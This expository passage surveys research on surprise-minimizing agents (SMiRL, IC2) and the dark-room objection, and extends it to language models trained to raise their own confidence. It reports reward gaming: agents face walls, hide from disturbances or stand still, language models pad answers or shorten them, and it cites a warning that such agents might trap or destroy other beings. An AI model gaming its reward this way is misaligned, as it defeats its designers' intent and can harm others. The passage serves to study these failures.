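| 3 | 34 | No shock, or a mild, familiar or strong one | 88.2% |
| 4 | 91 | Familiar shock only | 59.3% |

People gave themselves strong shocks even when they could have pressed a harmless button. The fourth experiment lasted 6 minutes instead of 15, and the researchers gave some participants pleasant topics to think about and others unpleasant ones. The kind of topic made no significant difference to how many shocked themselves. Eder and colleagues conclude that curiosity explains the shocks better than a wish to avoid thinking.

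In the two experiments that recorded timing, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes and less as time went on. If growing boredom drove them, they should have pressed more over time. The decline fits curiosity about what the buttons feel like, since each press leaves less to learn. Both information gain and falling prediction error predict it.

Other results are less clear. Eder and colleagues attribute the lower share in the second experiment to the trial presses, which had already satisfied some of the participants' curiosity. But a difference as large as the one between the first two groups would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The median number of shocks also rose, from 10 to 22. People don't need 22 shocks to learn what four buttons do, so many of them probably wanted stimulation as well. Boredom may have contributed, since people who were more bored gave themselves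 more shocks in the first experiment, though not reliably in the second or third.

### Infants who look away

Unlike infants, adults know that a psychologist who provides a button may want to see whether they press it. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged 7 and 8 months a series of animations in which a screen repeatedly rose to reveal either a toy or nothing. They could also calculate how surprising each event was. Each animation ran until the infant looked away for a full second.

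Kidd and colleagues calculated surprise the same way as the counting agent in the two rooms, starting the count of each possible event at one. If a toy has appeared ten times in a row, its next appearance has a surprise of 0.13 bits and its absence 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when an event had very low or very high surprise, and least likely at about 1.25 bits. The effect was small in this experiment but considerably larger in a second, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes.

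An infant that minimized surprise would keep watching a toy that always appeared. The result therefore counts against the simplest surprise-minimizing agent, the one the dark-room objection describes. Kiverstein and colleagues cite it as support for their account, along with a 1957 experiment in which rats preferred parts of a maze slightly more complex than those they were used to. But Kidd and colleagues measured how surprising each event was, not whether the infants' prediction error was falling. Random events that always carried 1.25 bits of surprise would be ideal by their measure, even though the infant's error would never fall.

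They also found that the model's uncertainty about how often each event occurred didn't reliably predict when infants looked away. That uncertainty is closer to how much the infant had left to learn, so the result is weak evidence against both learning-based replies. It is weak because the data were noisy and the model may not match what infants learn.

The preferred level of complexity also changes. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) describes a preference for medium complexity in infants, children and adults, and reports that attention shifts to more complex material as people learn. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) cites several studies in which the maximum image complexity that infants liked increased with age. All three replies are consistent with this. As a creature learns, familiar material offers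 less information and less error to reduce. A fixed prior preference for about 1.25 bits of surprise would have the same effect, because the creature would need more complex material to reach that level.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing infants two sequences with the same average surprise, one random and one learnable. Surprise would stay level in the random sequence, but would start higher and end lower in the learnable one. If infants watched the learnable sequence longer, that would favour falling error or information gain over a fixed preference for moderate surprise.

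## Rewarding familiar states in unstable environments

The designer of an artificial agent chooses its reward, whereas psychologists have to infer what keeps an infant watching. SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) gives an agent a higher reward the more its current state resembles its past states. Berseth and colleagues released the first version of the paper in December 2019 and the final one in February 2021, and gave a talk on it that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

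The basic SMiRL agent is very close to the counting agent in the two rooms. It has no prior preferences and no reward for information or for falling prediction error. It still learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs and keep its balance rather than look for a dark corner, because Berseth and colleagues put it in environments that don't stay stable on their own.

### The reward, step by step

SMiRL keeps a record of the states the agent has visited in the current episode and fits a density model to them. The model's parameters, written θ, summarize the record. Each step then goes as follows:

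1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. The program calculates the reward r = log p(s) from the model as it stood before s arrived.
3. The program adds s to the record and fits the model again.

At the end of the episode, the program clears the record. The policy carries over to the next episode, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gradually improves it.

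The order of the second and third steps matters. If the program updated the model first, it would judge each state using a model that already included that state, so a completely new state would look less surprising than it was.

In Tetris, the density model records how often each square on the board has been filled. It treats the squares as independent, so the surprise of a whole board is the sum of the surprises of its squares. For quantities such as the angle of a joint, the model can use a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the values so far. Each feature's surprise then follows the squared-error formula given for predictive processing. The agent does best when each feature stays near its average and that average is steady.

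The same Tetris board can earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, depending on what came before. The board alone doesn't determine the reward, so Berseth and colleagues also give the policy θ and the number of steps so far. The reward is then a fixed function of the policy's inputs, and standard learning algorithms apply.

The step count is necessary because θ alone doesn't show how easily the model will change. If a square has been filled three quarters of the time, one more observation changes that fraction a lot after 4 steps but hardly at all after 400. Creus Castanyer and Romoff later used the same technique for novelty-seeking rewards, which also change as the agent gains experience, and found that it improved several of them (*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, 2023).

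With access to θ, the agent can also plan for changes in its own model. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) describes two ways to earn the reward. The agent can go to states that are already familiar, or to states that will change the model so that later states become familiar. Berseth attributes the more complex behaviour to the second.

### A run with one feature

Suppose the state has a single feature, a lamp that is off (0) or on (1). As with the counting agent, the model starts with a count of one for each value.

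If the lamp is off at every step, the first 0 has a surprise of 1 bit, the second 0.58, the third 0.42 and the tenth 0.14. If the lamp came on at the tenth step instead, that 1 would have a surprise of 3.46 bits. The agent prefers 0 only because the lamp was off at the start, and has no built-in preference for darkness.

| Ten steps | Total surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| Off throughout | 3.46 |
| On once, off nine times | 6.78 |
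| Off for two steps, then on for eight | 8.95 |
| Off five times, on five times | 11.44 |

The totals depend only on how many times each state occurs, not on the order. A 1 at the first step adds only 1 bit of surprise, compared with 3.46 at the tenth, but it makes every later 0 more surprising, so the total is 6.78 bits either way. An agent that looked only at its next reward would therefore underestimate how much surprise early variety adds.

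### What the reward limits

Berseth and colleagues justify the reward by showing that an agent's total surprise is an upper bound on an entropy. Take any point in an episode, with the history so far fixed. The model is then fixed too, so the average surprise of the next state is a cross-entropy and can't be smaller than H(s | history), the entropy of that state given the history. Adding this up over the episode gives

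average total surprise ≥ H(s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

because the entropy of a whole sequence is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given the steps before it. An agent that maximizes the sum of log p(s) is pushing down the left-hand side, which limits how varied its episodes can be.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a slightly different form, in which the right-hand side adds up the entropy of the state at each step, calculated separately. This form holds for a model fixed in advance, but it can fail for one fitted to the episode. Suppose the lamp stays off for all ten steps in half of the episodes and on for all ten in the other half. Across episodes, each step has an entropy of 1 bit, for a total of 10 bits, but the agent's surprise is only 3.46 bits per episode. SMiRL therefore rewards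 sameness within an episode, and an agent can settle into a different routine in each episode without penalty.

The bound can also be loose. If two lamps always go on and off together at random, their joint entropy is 1 bit per step, but a model that treats them as independent will average 2 bits of surprise. An agent with that model can't use the correlation to predict the lamps, so it can lower its surprise only by making them change less.

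### When doing nothing stops working

In the example, an agent that leaves the lamp off has the lowest possible surprise over ten steps, so it has nothing to learn. Now suppose the lamp goes on and off at random until the agent reaches a switch, which takes two steps, and turns the lamp off for good. An agent that does nothing averages 10.8 bits of total surprise, while one that goes to the switch averages 6.5. The reward is the same as before, but the agent now has to act to maximize it.

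Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable when falling objects, opponents or outside forces keep producing new situations, so that an agent must counteract these changes to keep its experience steady. The room in the dark-room argument, by contrast, never changes on its own. Berseth argues that the real world is unstable in this sense, and that simple simulated worlds, where little happens until the agent acts, have misled researchers about what agents need.

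Tetris is a good example. Berseth and colleagues used a board 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. A player who never completes a row can fill at most three squares in each of the ten rows, which is enough for 10 pieces. To keep the pile from growing, the player has to clear three rows for every four pieces.

The agent gets no reward for clearing a row, but clearing rows keeps surprise low. The episode begins with an empty board, so the model soon assigns most squares a high probability of being empty. A square adds the most surprise when it is full as often as it is empty. If the pile keeps climbing to the top and starting over, many squares alternate between full and empty, and each adds surprise, whereas only the squares near the bottom change if the agent keeps clearing rows.

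Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) are more critical. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, they say that SMiRL avoids the dark room by relying on environments that change without the agent and by limiting its use to them. The criticism is fair, because a dark room would still satisfy SMiRL's objective. Unstable environments either have no dark rooms or have them only where the agent needs some skill to reach them.

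### Tetris, Doom and simulated bodies

After 3,000 epochs of training, the Tetris agents of Berseth and colleagues played almost perfectly and no longer lost games. The result covers six training runs with different random seeds, and it matched that of an agent trained directly on the game's own reward. (Berseth's account of the early version gives 2,000 epochs.)

For comparison, the researchers trained agents on two novelty-seeking rewards. The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, rewards an agent when it fails to predict the result of its action. Random network distillation, or RND, trains one neural network to imitate another that is fixed and random, and rewards the agent where the imitation is still poor. In Tetris, the ICM agent built more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, so its scores fell as training went on.

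Hugessen and colleagues repeated the Tetris experiment with five seeds. Their surprise-minimizing agents also learned to survive consistently for 200 steps, the maximum episode length. They report that low surprise was a better learning signal than the game's own reward. According to their appendix, the agent trained on the game's reward received 0 at every step and −100 when it lost, so it got no feedback on a bad move until the game was over, whereas the surprise-minimizing agent got useful feedback after every piece.

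In the Doom scenario TakeCover, monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge them, though probably not out of self-preservation, given how the experiments were set up.

Minimizing total surprise can give an agent a reason to cut the episode short, and early versions of the SMiRL agents did this. Berseth and colleagues responded with "god mode", a Doom setting in which the player can't die, and with soft resets, which restart the game after a loss while the episode continues. With these changes, the agent can't end the episode by dying. In god mode, it dodges fireballs because an explosion would fill the screen with an unusual picture, not to stay alive.

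The humanoid tasks use a simulated two-legged body that moves in a plane. Berseth and colleagues ran each task with 12 seeds and measured how often the body fell.

| Task | Source of instability |
|---|---|
| Cliff | The body starts out sliding towards an edge |
| Treadmill | The platform carries the body backwards |
| Pedestal | Random forces push the body, and objects hit it |
| Walk | The body is still learning to walk |

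On the cliff, the agent learned to brace against the ground and steady itself at the edge, so it fell much less often. On the treadmill, it learned to jump forward to stay on longer. ICM agents learned to jump off the cliff and roll around on the treadmill, because there are many different ways to fall.

Standing is unstable for a body like this, while lying on the floor is very stable. An agent that had already fallen over on flat ground, with nothing to disturb it, would have little reason to get up. The cliff and the moving platform matter because a fall there leads to a long series of unfamiliar positions. The agent's behavior therefore depends partly on how the tasks were designed, just as the mountain car's behavior depended partly on the training landscape that Friston and colleagues built.

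### Accepting surprise to reach a quiet room

HauntedHouse tests whether a SMiRL agent will accept surprise now to have less later. The agent starts on the left side of a map, where enemies follow it. A room on the far right is safe because the enemies can't enter it. To reach it, the agent has to pass through doors whose positions change between episodes, so the trip is more surprising than staying near the start.

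The trip reduces the agent's total surprise only if the episode lasts long enough. Suppose that surprise is 2 bits per step near the enemies, 4 bits per step during the 20-step trip, and 0.2 bits per step in the safe room. The trip then adds 40 bits compared with staying, but surprise is 1.8 bits lower at every step after the agent arrives. Total surprise is therefore lower if at least 23 steps remain on arrival.

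The agents learned to make this trip only when Berseth and colleagues added an exploration bonus that rewarded rarely visited places. The route through the doors has the lower total surprise, so the objective favors it. Without the bonus, the agents couldn't learn this because they had never been to the safe room, and the reward at each step along the way discouraged them from going.

HauntedHouse also shows how much the description of a result depends on the task. The safe room is a dark room by the definition of Fickinger and colleagues, and the agent is rewarded there because nothing more happens. Reaching it counts as success in this environment because the journey is difficult and takes skill.

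Rewards for novelty and familiarity can work together here because they can measure different things. Berseth explains that ICM measures how badly the agent predicts the effects of its actions, while SMiRL measures how unusual its states are. An agent can therefore try actions whose effects it doesn't know and still prefer familiar states. On the treadmill, the combination did better than SMiRL alone.

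### The entropy gap

To check which environments suit their method, Berseth and colleagues subtracted the entropy of the states under a random policy from the entropy under a trained one. The difference is negative if the states became more orderly after training and positive if they became more varied.

| Environment | Entropy gap |
|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −10.4 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +14.3 |

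In DefendTheLine, monsters attack the player from the other end of a room, and a player acting at random doesn't stop them. In Berzerk, the player runs through mazes full of armed robots, and a player who survives sees more mazes. The sizes of the entropy gaps aren't comparable between games, because a state with more features can have more entropy, but the signs of the gaps are informative.

Most Atari games resemble Berzerk in this respect, so by this test, a reward for familiar states shouldn't produce good play in them. Later results largely fit this prediction. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did poorly in most of the Atari games they tried. It did best in Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, and they explain that low entropy in this game corresponds closely to avoiding cars. But the surprise-minimizing agent that Hugessen and colleagues trained on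 Freeway scored zero. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and the chicken can avoid cars either by crossing carefully or by never crossing.

The test requires a trained policy, so a designer can't use it to predict whether training will be worthwhile. Its result also depends on how well a random policy does. Hugessen and colleagues built an environment called Butterflies, in which an agent catches randomly moving butterflies. Each catch makes the map more predictable, so order and score always increase together. But when they filled the map with butterflies, a random agent caught many by accident, which left little entropy for a skilled agent to remove. A small gap between the two agents therefore doesn't show that order and score are unrelated. Hugessen and colleagues still used the comparison with a random agent as a signal for choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise.

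### Seeding the model with examples

Berseth and colleagues also put example states into the agent's record before the episode begins, so the agent finds those states familiar without having visited them. In Tetris, for instance, a designer can supply a picture of a board and the agent will try to build something like it. The examples contain only states, so nobody has to show the agent which actions lead to them.

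The lamp example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the lamp starts off and an episode lasts 100 steps. With no examples in the record, leaving the lamp off gives a total surprise of 6.7 bits, so the agent leaves it off. Adding 20 examples of a lit lamp to the record raises that total to 77 bits. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the switch and then keeps the lamp on, the total is 49 bits, so it goes to the switch.

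SMiRL's 20 examples act as a prior, much like the expectations that Friston credits to evolution. Their influence fades within an episode, just as the learned preferences discussed earlier wear off as a creature gets used to the dark. After 20 steps with the lamp off, on and off are equally familiar. But the examples have an advantage over learned preferences because the program clears the record and restores them at the end of every episode, so the agent starts the next one with its original preference.

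Putting examples in the record makes SMiRL more useful, but less interesting as a reply to the dark-room objection. An agent with an empty record shows what low surprise can produce without a goal, whereas with examples, a designer has chosen the goal and expressed it as a set of familiar states. The agent may also pursue things the designer didn't intend, because it is rewarded for reproducing every feature of the examples. If the lamp was lit in all the pictures of a tidy room, the agent will try to keep the lamp on as well as keep the room tidy.

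### Familiarity as a second reward

Berseth and colleagues also added the SMiRL reward to ordinary task rewards:

r = r_task + α log p(s)

A reward for familiar states can be added to the task reward, with a weight α that sets how much familiarity counts. In experiments, this addition sometimes sped up learning. It seems most likely to help where mistakes lead to unusual states, such as falls, because the familiarity reward then drops before the task reward reflects the mistake.

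*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) tests this in a simulated office building. A controller sets the price of electricity for each hour, and simulated workers move some of their use to cheaper hours. The controller gets more reward when the building pays the utility less. Its SMiRL reward is high when the workers' hourly consumption resembles that of previous days.

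| Weight α | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reached its best reward after about 110,000 steps |
| 0.01 | No significant benefit |
| 0.12 | Reached the same reward after about 50,000 steps |
| 0.25 or more | Settled on a worse result than with no SMiRL reward |

With the best weight, the controller learned about twice as fast and consumption varied less from day to day. Arnold and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour is generally predictable, and that a preference for stable consumption helps the controller learn the patterns. They note that entropy fell as reward rose. But entropy also fell for the ordinary controller once it had learned the task, so good prices could have caused some of the order instead of resulting from it.

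The range of useful weights is narrow. Doubling the best weight gave worse results than leaving out the surprise-minimization reward, and Arnold and colleagues suspect that too much surprise minimization hindered exploration, as it did in HauntedHouse. The best weight also depends on the scale of both rewards, so 0.12 applies only to this simulation. Each step is a day, so 50,000 steps are about 137 years, and a controller in a real office would have to do nearly all of its learning in simulation first.

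The controller also learned to shift consumption from the expensive hours to the hours just before them. As a side effect, this created a new peak, which would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues attribute the peaks to a cost that their simulation left out, not to the SMiRL reward, and they propose changing the task reward to spread consumption more evenly. Still, a peak at the same time every day is familiar, so the SMiRL reward gives the controller no reason to avoid it.

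*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) applies a related idea to the agent's actions instead of what happens to it. The method combines the task reward with a penalty on the entropy of the agent's action sequence, given its information about the states it passes through. The penalty doesn't discourage the agent from entering a noisy room as long as its actions there are predictable. The agent could minimize the penalty by repeating one action forever, which would be its equivalent of the dark room, and only the task reward prevents this.

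### When order and score coincide

In Tetris, the Doom scenarios and the humanoid tasks, doing well largely means lasting longer or avoiding harm. Losing at Tetris and falling off a platform are bad for the score and unusual for an agent that normally avoids them. Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because conditions keep getting worse unless the agent acts. Their results show that a reward with no information about the task can produce skilled behaviour in such environments, but not how common such tasks are.

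Hugessen and colleagues studied MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games that were not designed to test entropy-based rewards. In three of them, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the score ended up with about the same entropy as a random agent, so no reward based on entropy alone could distinguish good players from bad ones in those games.

Even where order and score coincide, rewarding order may not be the best way to get a high score. Furutanpey and Dustdar ran several methods with 15 seeds each on a Butterflies map of 10 by 10 squares.

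| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 |
| RND | 3.26 |
| Trained on the number of catches | 4.11 |

SMiRL did only slightly better than random movement, and RND, which seeks novelty, beat it in an environment meant to favour surprise minimization. This may be because a map with one butterfly fewer is new, so a catch can also attract a novelty-seeker. However, the small map is an easy test. Hugessen and colleagues found that random agents caught most of the butterflies on a map of this size, but that the surprise-minimizing agent clearly outperformed both the random and the surprise-seeking agents on a map of 32 by 32 squares.

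Butterflies also shows what an agent may do to the things that make its world unpredictable. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended surprise minimization to agents that see only part of their surroundings, partly because a SMiRL agent with a limited view can hide from whatever moves. The agents in the paper look for moving objects and stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots with this objective would probably learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent among living things might trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its future uncertainty more.

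## Trained agents that stand still, hide or look away

Berseth and colleagues rewarded agents for being in familiar states, and got skilled behaviour by choosing environments that didn't stay predictable on their own. Other researchers have trained agents on the same reward, or a very similar one, in environments where surprise is easier to keep low. Some of those agents stood in one place, some stayed in empty rooms, and some turned to face a wall.

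### A maze and a field of butterflies

Hugessen and colleagues compared a surprise-minimizing agent with a surprise-maximizing one in two simple grid worlds. The first agent receives the SMiRL reward and the second receives its negative. The worlds are Butterflies, where butterflies move randomly, and Maze, where only the agent moves and one square is the goal.

Each world comes in a small version of 10 by 10 squares and a large one of 32 by 32. Episodes always last 100 steps on the small maps, 250 in the large maze and 500 on the large butterfly map. The researchers trained each agent for 10 million steps with each of five random seeds. They counted a point for reaching the goal or catching a butterfly, but neither of these agents received the points as reward.

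| World | Surprise-minimizing agent | Surprise-maximizing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Stands still | Moves through the maze and consistently finds the goal |
| Butterflies | Catches butterflies | Avoids catching them |

The same density model explains both rows. It keeps a separate probability for each type of object in each square. If an object spends equal time in each of ten squares, each of those squares has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the object adds 4.7 bits of surprise at every step. An object that never moves adds almost nothing once the model has adjusted to it.

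In the maze, the agent is the only thing that moves, so it can remove nearly all of its surprise by standing still. In Butterflies, an agent that stands still is still surprised by the movements of every butterfly. Chasing a butterfly makes the agent's own position less predictable for a while, but catching it ends that butterfly's movements for the rest of the episode. The surprise-maximizing agent has the opposite incentives. It finds the goal of the maze because it visits many squares.

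The surprise-minimizing agent had the lowest or nearly the lowest surprise in every environment, so it did well by its own reward, and its inactivity was not a failure to learn. In the maze, its surprise was only a little below that of an agent acting at random, while the surprise-maximizing agent's was far higher. No behaviour could have reduced surprise much in the maze, and standing still was enough to achieve the small reduction available.

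The surprise-minimizing agent's score of zero in Freeway probably has a similar explanation. The agents learned from screen images, and the density model fitted a normal distribution to each pixel. Traffic crosses the screen whatever the player does, so the chicken's position is one of the few things the agent can keep constant. But the player scores only when the chicken crosses the road. The surprise-maximizing agent, which had a reason to move the chicken, scored respectably compared with an agent trained on the game's points.

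### Empty rooms and blank walls

In the grid worlds of Hugessen and colleagues, the density model covers the whole map, so the agent can't reduce its surprise by ignoring a butterfly. Fickinger and colleagues generated maps of four rooms, some empty and others full of lights that changed colour at random. Their agents could see only a window of 5 by 5 squares (the paper's appendix gives 7 by 7), and the density model scored only what appeared in that window.

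The researchers counted how many of the four rooms each agent visited. The SMiRL agent explored poorly because it preferred the empty rooms and didn't enter the ones with flashing lights. It also reduced its surprise by turning to face a wall. By contrast, the lights distracted novelty-seeking RND agents from exploring the rest of the map.

SMiRL agents didn't always avoid the lights. In a similar map, Fickinger and colleagues added a switch that stopped the colours from changing. The SMiRL agents learned to press it, but the RND agents never did. A reward for low surprise can therefore lead an agent to control a disturbance or to get away from it, depending on which is easier in the map.

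The Atari games in which SMiRL did poorly were Berzerk, Assault and Space Invaders, where a player earns points by shooting enemies. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to SMiRL hiding from the enemies when it could. They ran six seeds for each method and reported the best three, so SMiRL's typical results may have been worse.

### Why looking away pays

An agent that faces a wall exploits the same loophole as the agent that closed its eyes in the two-room example, because a disturbance it doesn't observe doesn't add to its surprise.

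Suppose an agent sees three lights, each showing one of four colours at random, which gives it 6 bits of surprise per step. It can turn to a blank wall in one step, after which its surprise soon falls to zero. It could instead walk to a switch ten steps away that stops the lights, but if it has to keep them in view on the way, it accumulates 60 bits of surprise. Surprise eventually falls to zero either way, so turning to the wall gives the higher total reward. The switch becomes the better choice if it is within a step or so, or if lights are visible in every direction.

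The original version of SMiRL avoids this because its density model has access to the full state of the environment. When an agent has a limited view, the simplest alternative is to model its observations, but the agent can then reduce its surprise by looking away.

The same gap affects an argument for the free-energy principle. Friston offers a proof that low entropy in an agent's observations limits entropy in the outside world. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that the proof assumes a smooth, one-to-one correspondence between states of the world and observations. An agent that can't see behind itself has no such correspondence, because many different states of the world look the same to it. Its observations can be orderly even when the part of the world it can't see is disordered.

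### Making ignorance costly

Rhinehart and colleagues proposed a remedy called information capture, or IC2. Their agent keeps a belief about the whole environment, including the parts it can't see, and tries to make that belief certain and steady.

They explain the aim with the example of an agent in a field with trees, changing weather and a goat. An agent that seeks only predictable observations will go where little grows or moves. An agent that seeks certainty will find the goat and keep track of it, but will let the goat move as long as it can predict where the goat will go. An agent that seeks to keep its beliefs the same over time will find the goat and build a fence around it.

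The mathematics uses two distributions. The agent's belief at step t is q_t(z), where z is a latent state, meaning a description of the world in terms that the agent's model has learned for itself. The average of these beliefs over an episode is q̄(z), and the objective is to make the entropy of q̄ as low as possible. This entropy splits into two parts:

H(q̄) = average of H(q_t) + average of KL[q_t || q̄]

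The first part is the uncertainty within each belief, which the agent can lower by looking. The second is how much the beliefs differ between steps, which the agent can lower by stopping things from changing.

Suppose the lit room shows one of four random pictures at each step, and has a switch that freezes the picture. Leaving aside the agent's own position, the long-run averages in bits per step are:

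| What the agent does | Surprise of observations | Uncertainty within beliefs | Change between beliefs | H(q̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the dark and never looks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Watches the changing pictures | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Freezes the picture and returns to the dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent scored on its observations does as well by never looking as by stopping the changes in what it sees. If it is scored on H(q̄) instead, it has to stop the changes, and merely watching them is no better than not knowing about them. The agent may still end up in the dark room, but only after it has dealt with the disturbance in the other room.

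The IC2 reward at each step is −KL[q_t || q̄], with q̄ averaged over the episode so far, so it penalizes change between beliefs but not uncertainty within them. An agent that never looks and stays equally unsure throughout therefore scores as well as one that freezes the picture. Rhinehart and colleagues deliberately left this uncertainty unpenalized, to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a broader range of states that it can keep stable. They also tested a "niche creation" reward, which penalizes both parts of H(q̄), and a "certainty" reward, which penalizes only the uncertainty within beliefs.

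### How the agent learns what it cannot see

A belief about unseen objects requires a model that includes them. An agent that has never come across a goat can't be unsure where the goat is. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained two policies, one to explore and one to control, in repeated rounds:

1. Each policy plays 20 episodes.
2. The program uses all the episodes so far to train a latent state-space model, a neural network that infers hidden states from images and predicts how they will change.
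3. The exploration policy learns from a reward for reaching situations where seven versions of the model disagree.
4. The control policy learns from the IC2 reward, which the program calculates from the model's beliefs.

The exploration policy only gathers experience for the model. The control policy doesn't learn directly from those episodes and isn't rewarded for curiosity about the model.

The researchers used four environments, all with moving objects and a limited view for the agent. The small TwoRoom map is 5 by 5 squares. One room is empty and the other contains two moving particles. The agent sees 3 by 3 squares and can stop a particle permanently by tagging it. The large version is 15 by 15 squares, with five particles and a 5 by 5 view. In the third environment, a box bounces around a three-dimensional room, and the agent can freeze it or pin it against a wall. In the fourth, a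 Doom scenario called DefendTheCenter, monsters approach from all sides while the agent turns and shoots.

Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method with three seeds for 5 million steps and tested it in 150 episodes. They compared the methods with random actions and an "oracle" that had inside information about the environment. They also tested a reward for gaining information about the latent state, alone and added to niche creation.

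| Reward | Particles stopped, small map | Particles stopped, large map | Time box was captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on observations | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
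| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

SMiRL was worse than random actions at controlling its surroundings in all four environments. The SMiRL agent, trained to keep surprise low, had learned to spend much of its time in the empty room, whereas a random agent sometimes tags a particle by accident.

The information-gain agent looked at things but didn't act on them. In the small TwoRoom map, it kept an average of 55% of the particles in view, about twice as many as SMiRL, and stopped none. A stopped particle gives the agent no more information. In Doom, the agent turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in the middle of its view.

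IC2 came close to the oracle in the small map and matched it in Doom, which supports the idea that rewarding an agent for steady beliefs can make it look for disturbances and stop them. But its success is hard to credit to the objective alone, because niche creation follows the stated aim more closely, counting both uncertainty and change, and did much worse. In the large map, the niche-creation agent had none of the particles in view and stopped none. In Doom, it still looked away, even though its reward came from beliefs instead of observations. It tended to shoot the monsters visible at the start and then turn left and right over the area it had just cleared, to see as few new ones as possible.

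The certainty agent's behavior is even more puzzling. It saw only 1% of the particles in the small map, although according to the two-room table, hiding should have left it uncertain. Its model may have lost track of particles that were out of view, leaving nothing in its beliefs to be uncertain about. Rhinehart and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by how well the model represents beliefs. They attribute IC2's advantage over niche creation in Doom to the extra exploration that its reward encourages. In the small TwoRoom map, IC2 may also have benefited because an agent can hardly avoid glimpsing the particles, and each glimpse changes its beliefs until the particles stop.

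Adding information gain to niche creation also worked well in three of the four environments. The agent tended to pin the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. The researchers suggest that this remaining movement supplied information, which the agent's objective also rewarded. In Doom, this agent killed no monsters and kept more of them in view than any other agent did.

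### Language models rewarded for certainty

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models to raise their own certainty, usually to make them better at mathematics without giving them the answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The experiments show what can happen when a system can earn its reward by becoming more predictable. They do not test the dark-room argument, because their rewards concern the entropy of the model's outputs, whereas SMiRL and IC2 concern what an agent observes or believes about its environment.

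Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for low average entropy across the tokens of a response. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved from 11% to 27% on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. It was trained on the same problems, without their answers. On a broader set of 500 problems, it improved from 76.2% to 82.3%. A reward only for putting answers in the required format raised the two scores to 15.6% and 77.4%, so formatting explains only part of the gain.

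In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three certainty rewards on several models. Most models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions improved for about 20 training steps, then declined and ended up performing worse than at the start. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better and only slightly from better reasoning. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often show that a model is reconsidering. Models already trained to follow instructions improved little, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Prabhudesai and colleagues, who used only models of that kind.

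He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards on one small model and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. How it fell depended on the formula:

- **Average entropy per token.** The model filled its answers with repeated text. If 20 tokens have an entropy of 1 bit each, adding 180 repeated tokens with 0.01 bits each lowers the average from 1 bit to 0.11.
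- **Probability of the whole response.** The model gave very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12, and one of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59.
- **Distance from a uniform distribution, or agreement with a majority vote.** The model got worse more slowly. With the most stable settings the researchers could find for the majority vote, it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

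He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. For 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether that was right or wrong. Greater confidence helps when a model's first preference is usually correct, which explains how the same reward can produce both the early gains and the later errors.

The most extreme collapse resembles an agent that stands still. In majority-vote training, the model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes how training can continue until the model gives the same answer to every problem, with perfect agreement and very low accuracy. Ding and colleagues had found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to the model parameters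 that all the problems share. Training on every problem strengthens a small shared bias towards one answer, while learning specific to one problem is strengthened only by training on that problem. In a small model, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared bias and brought it back by restoring the bias.

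## Rewards that combine seeking and reducing surprise

An agent that stands still in a quiet maze would explore it if its reward had the opposite sign, but the same change would make a butterfly-catching agent avoid butterflies. A designer who doesn't know how much an environment changes by itself can't tell which sign to use. Adding the two rewards together doesn't help if both come from the same density model:

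a(−log p) + b log p = (b − a) log p

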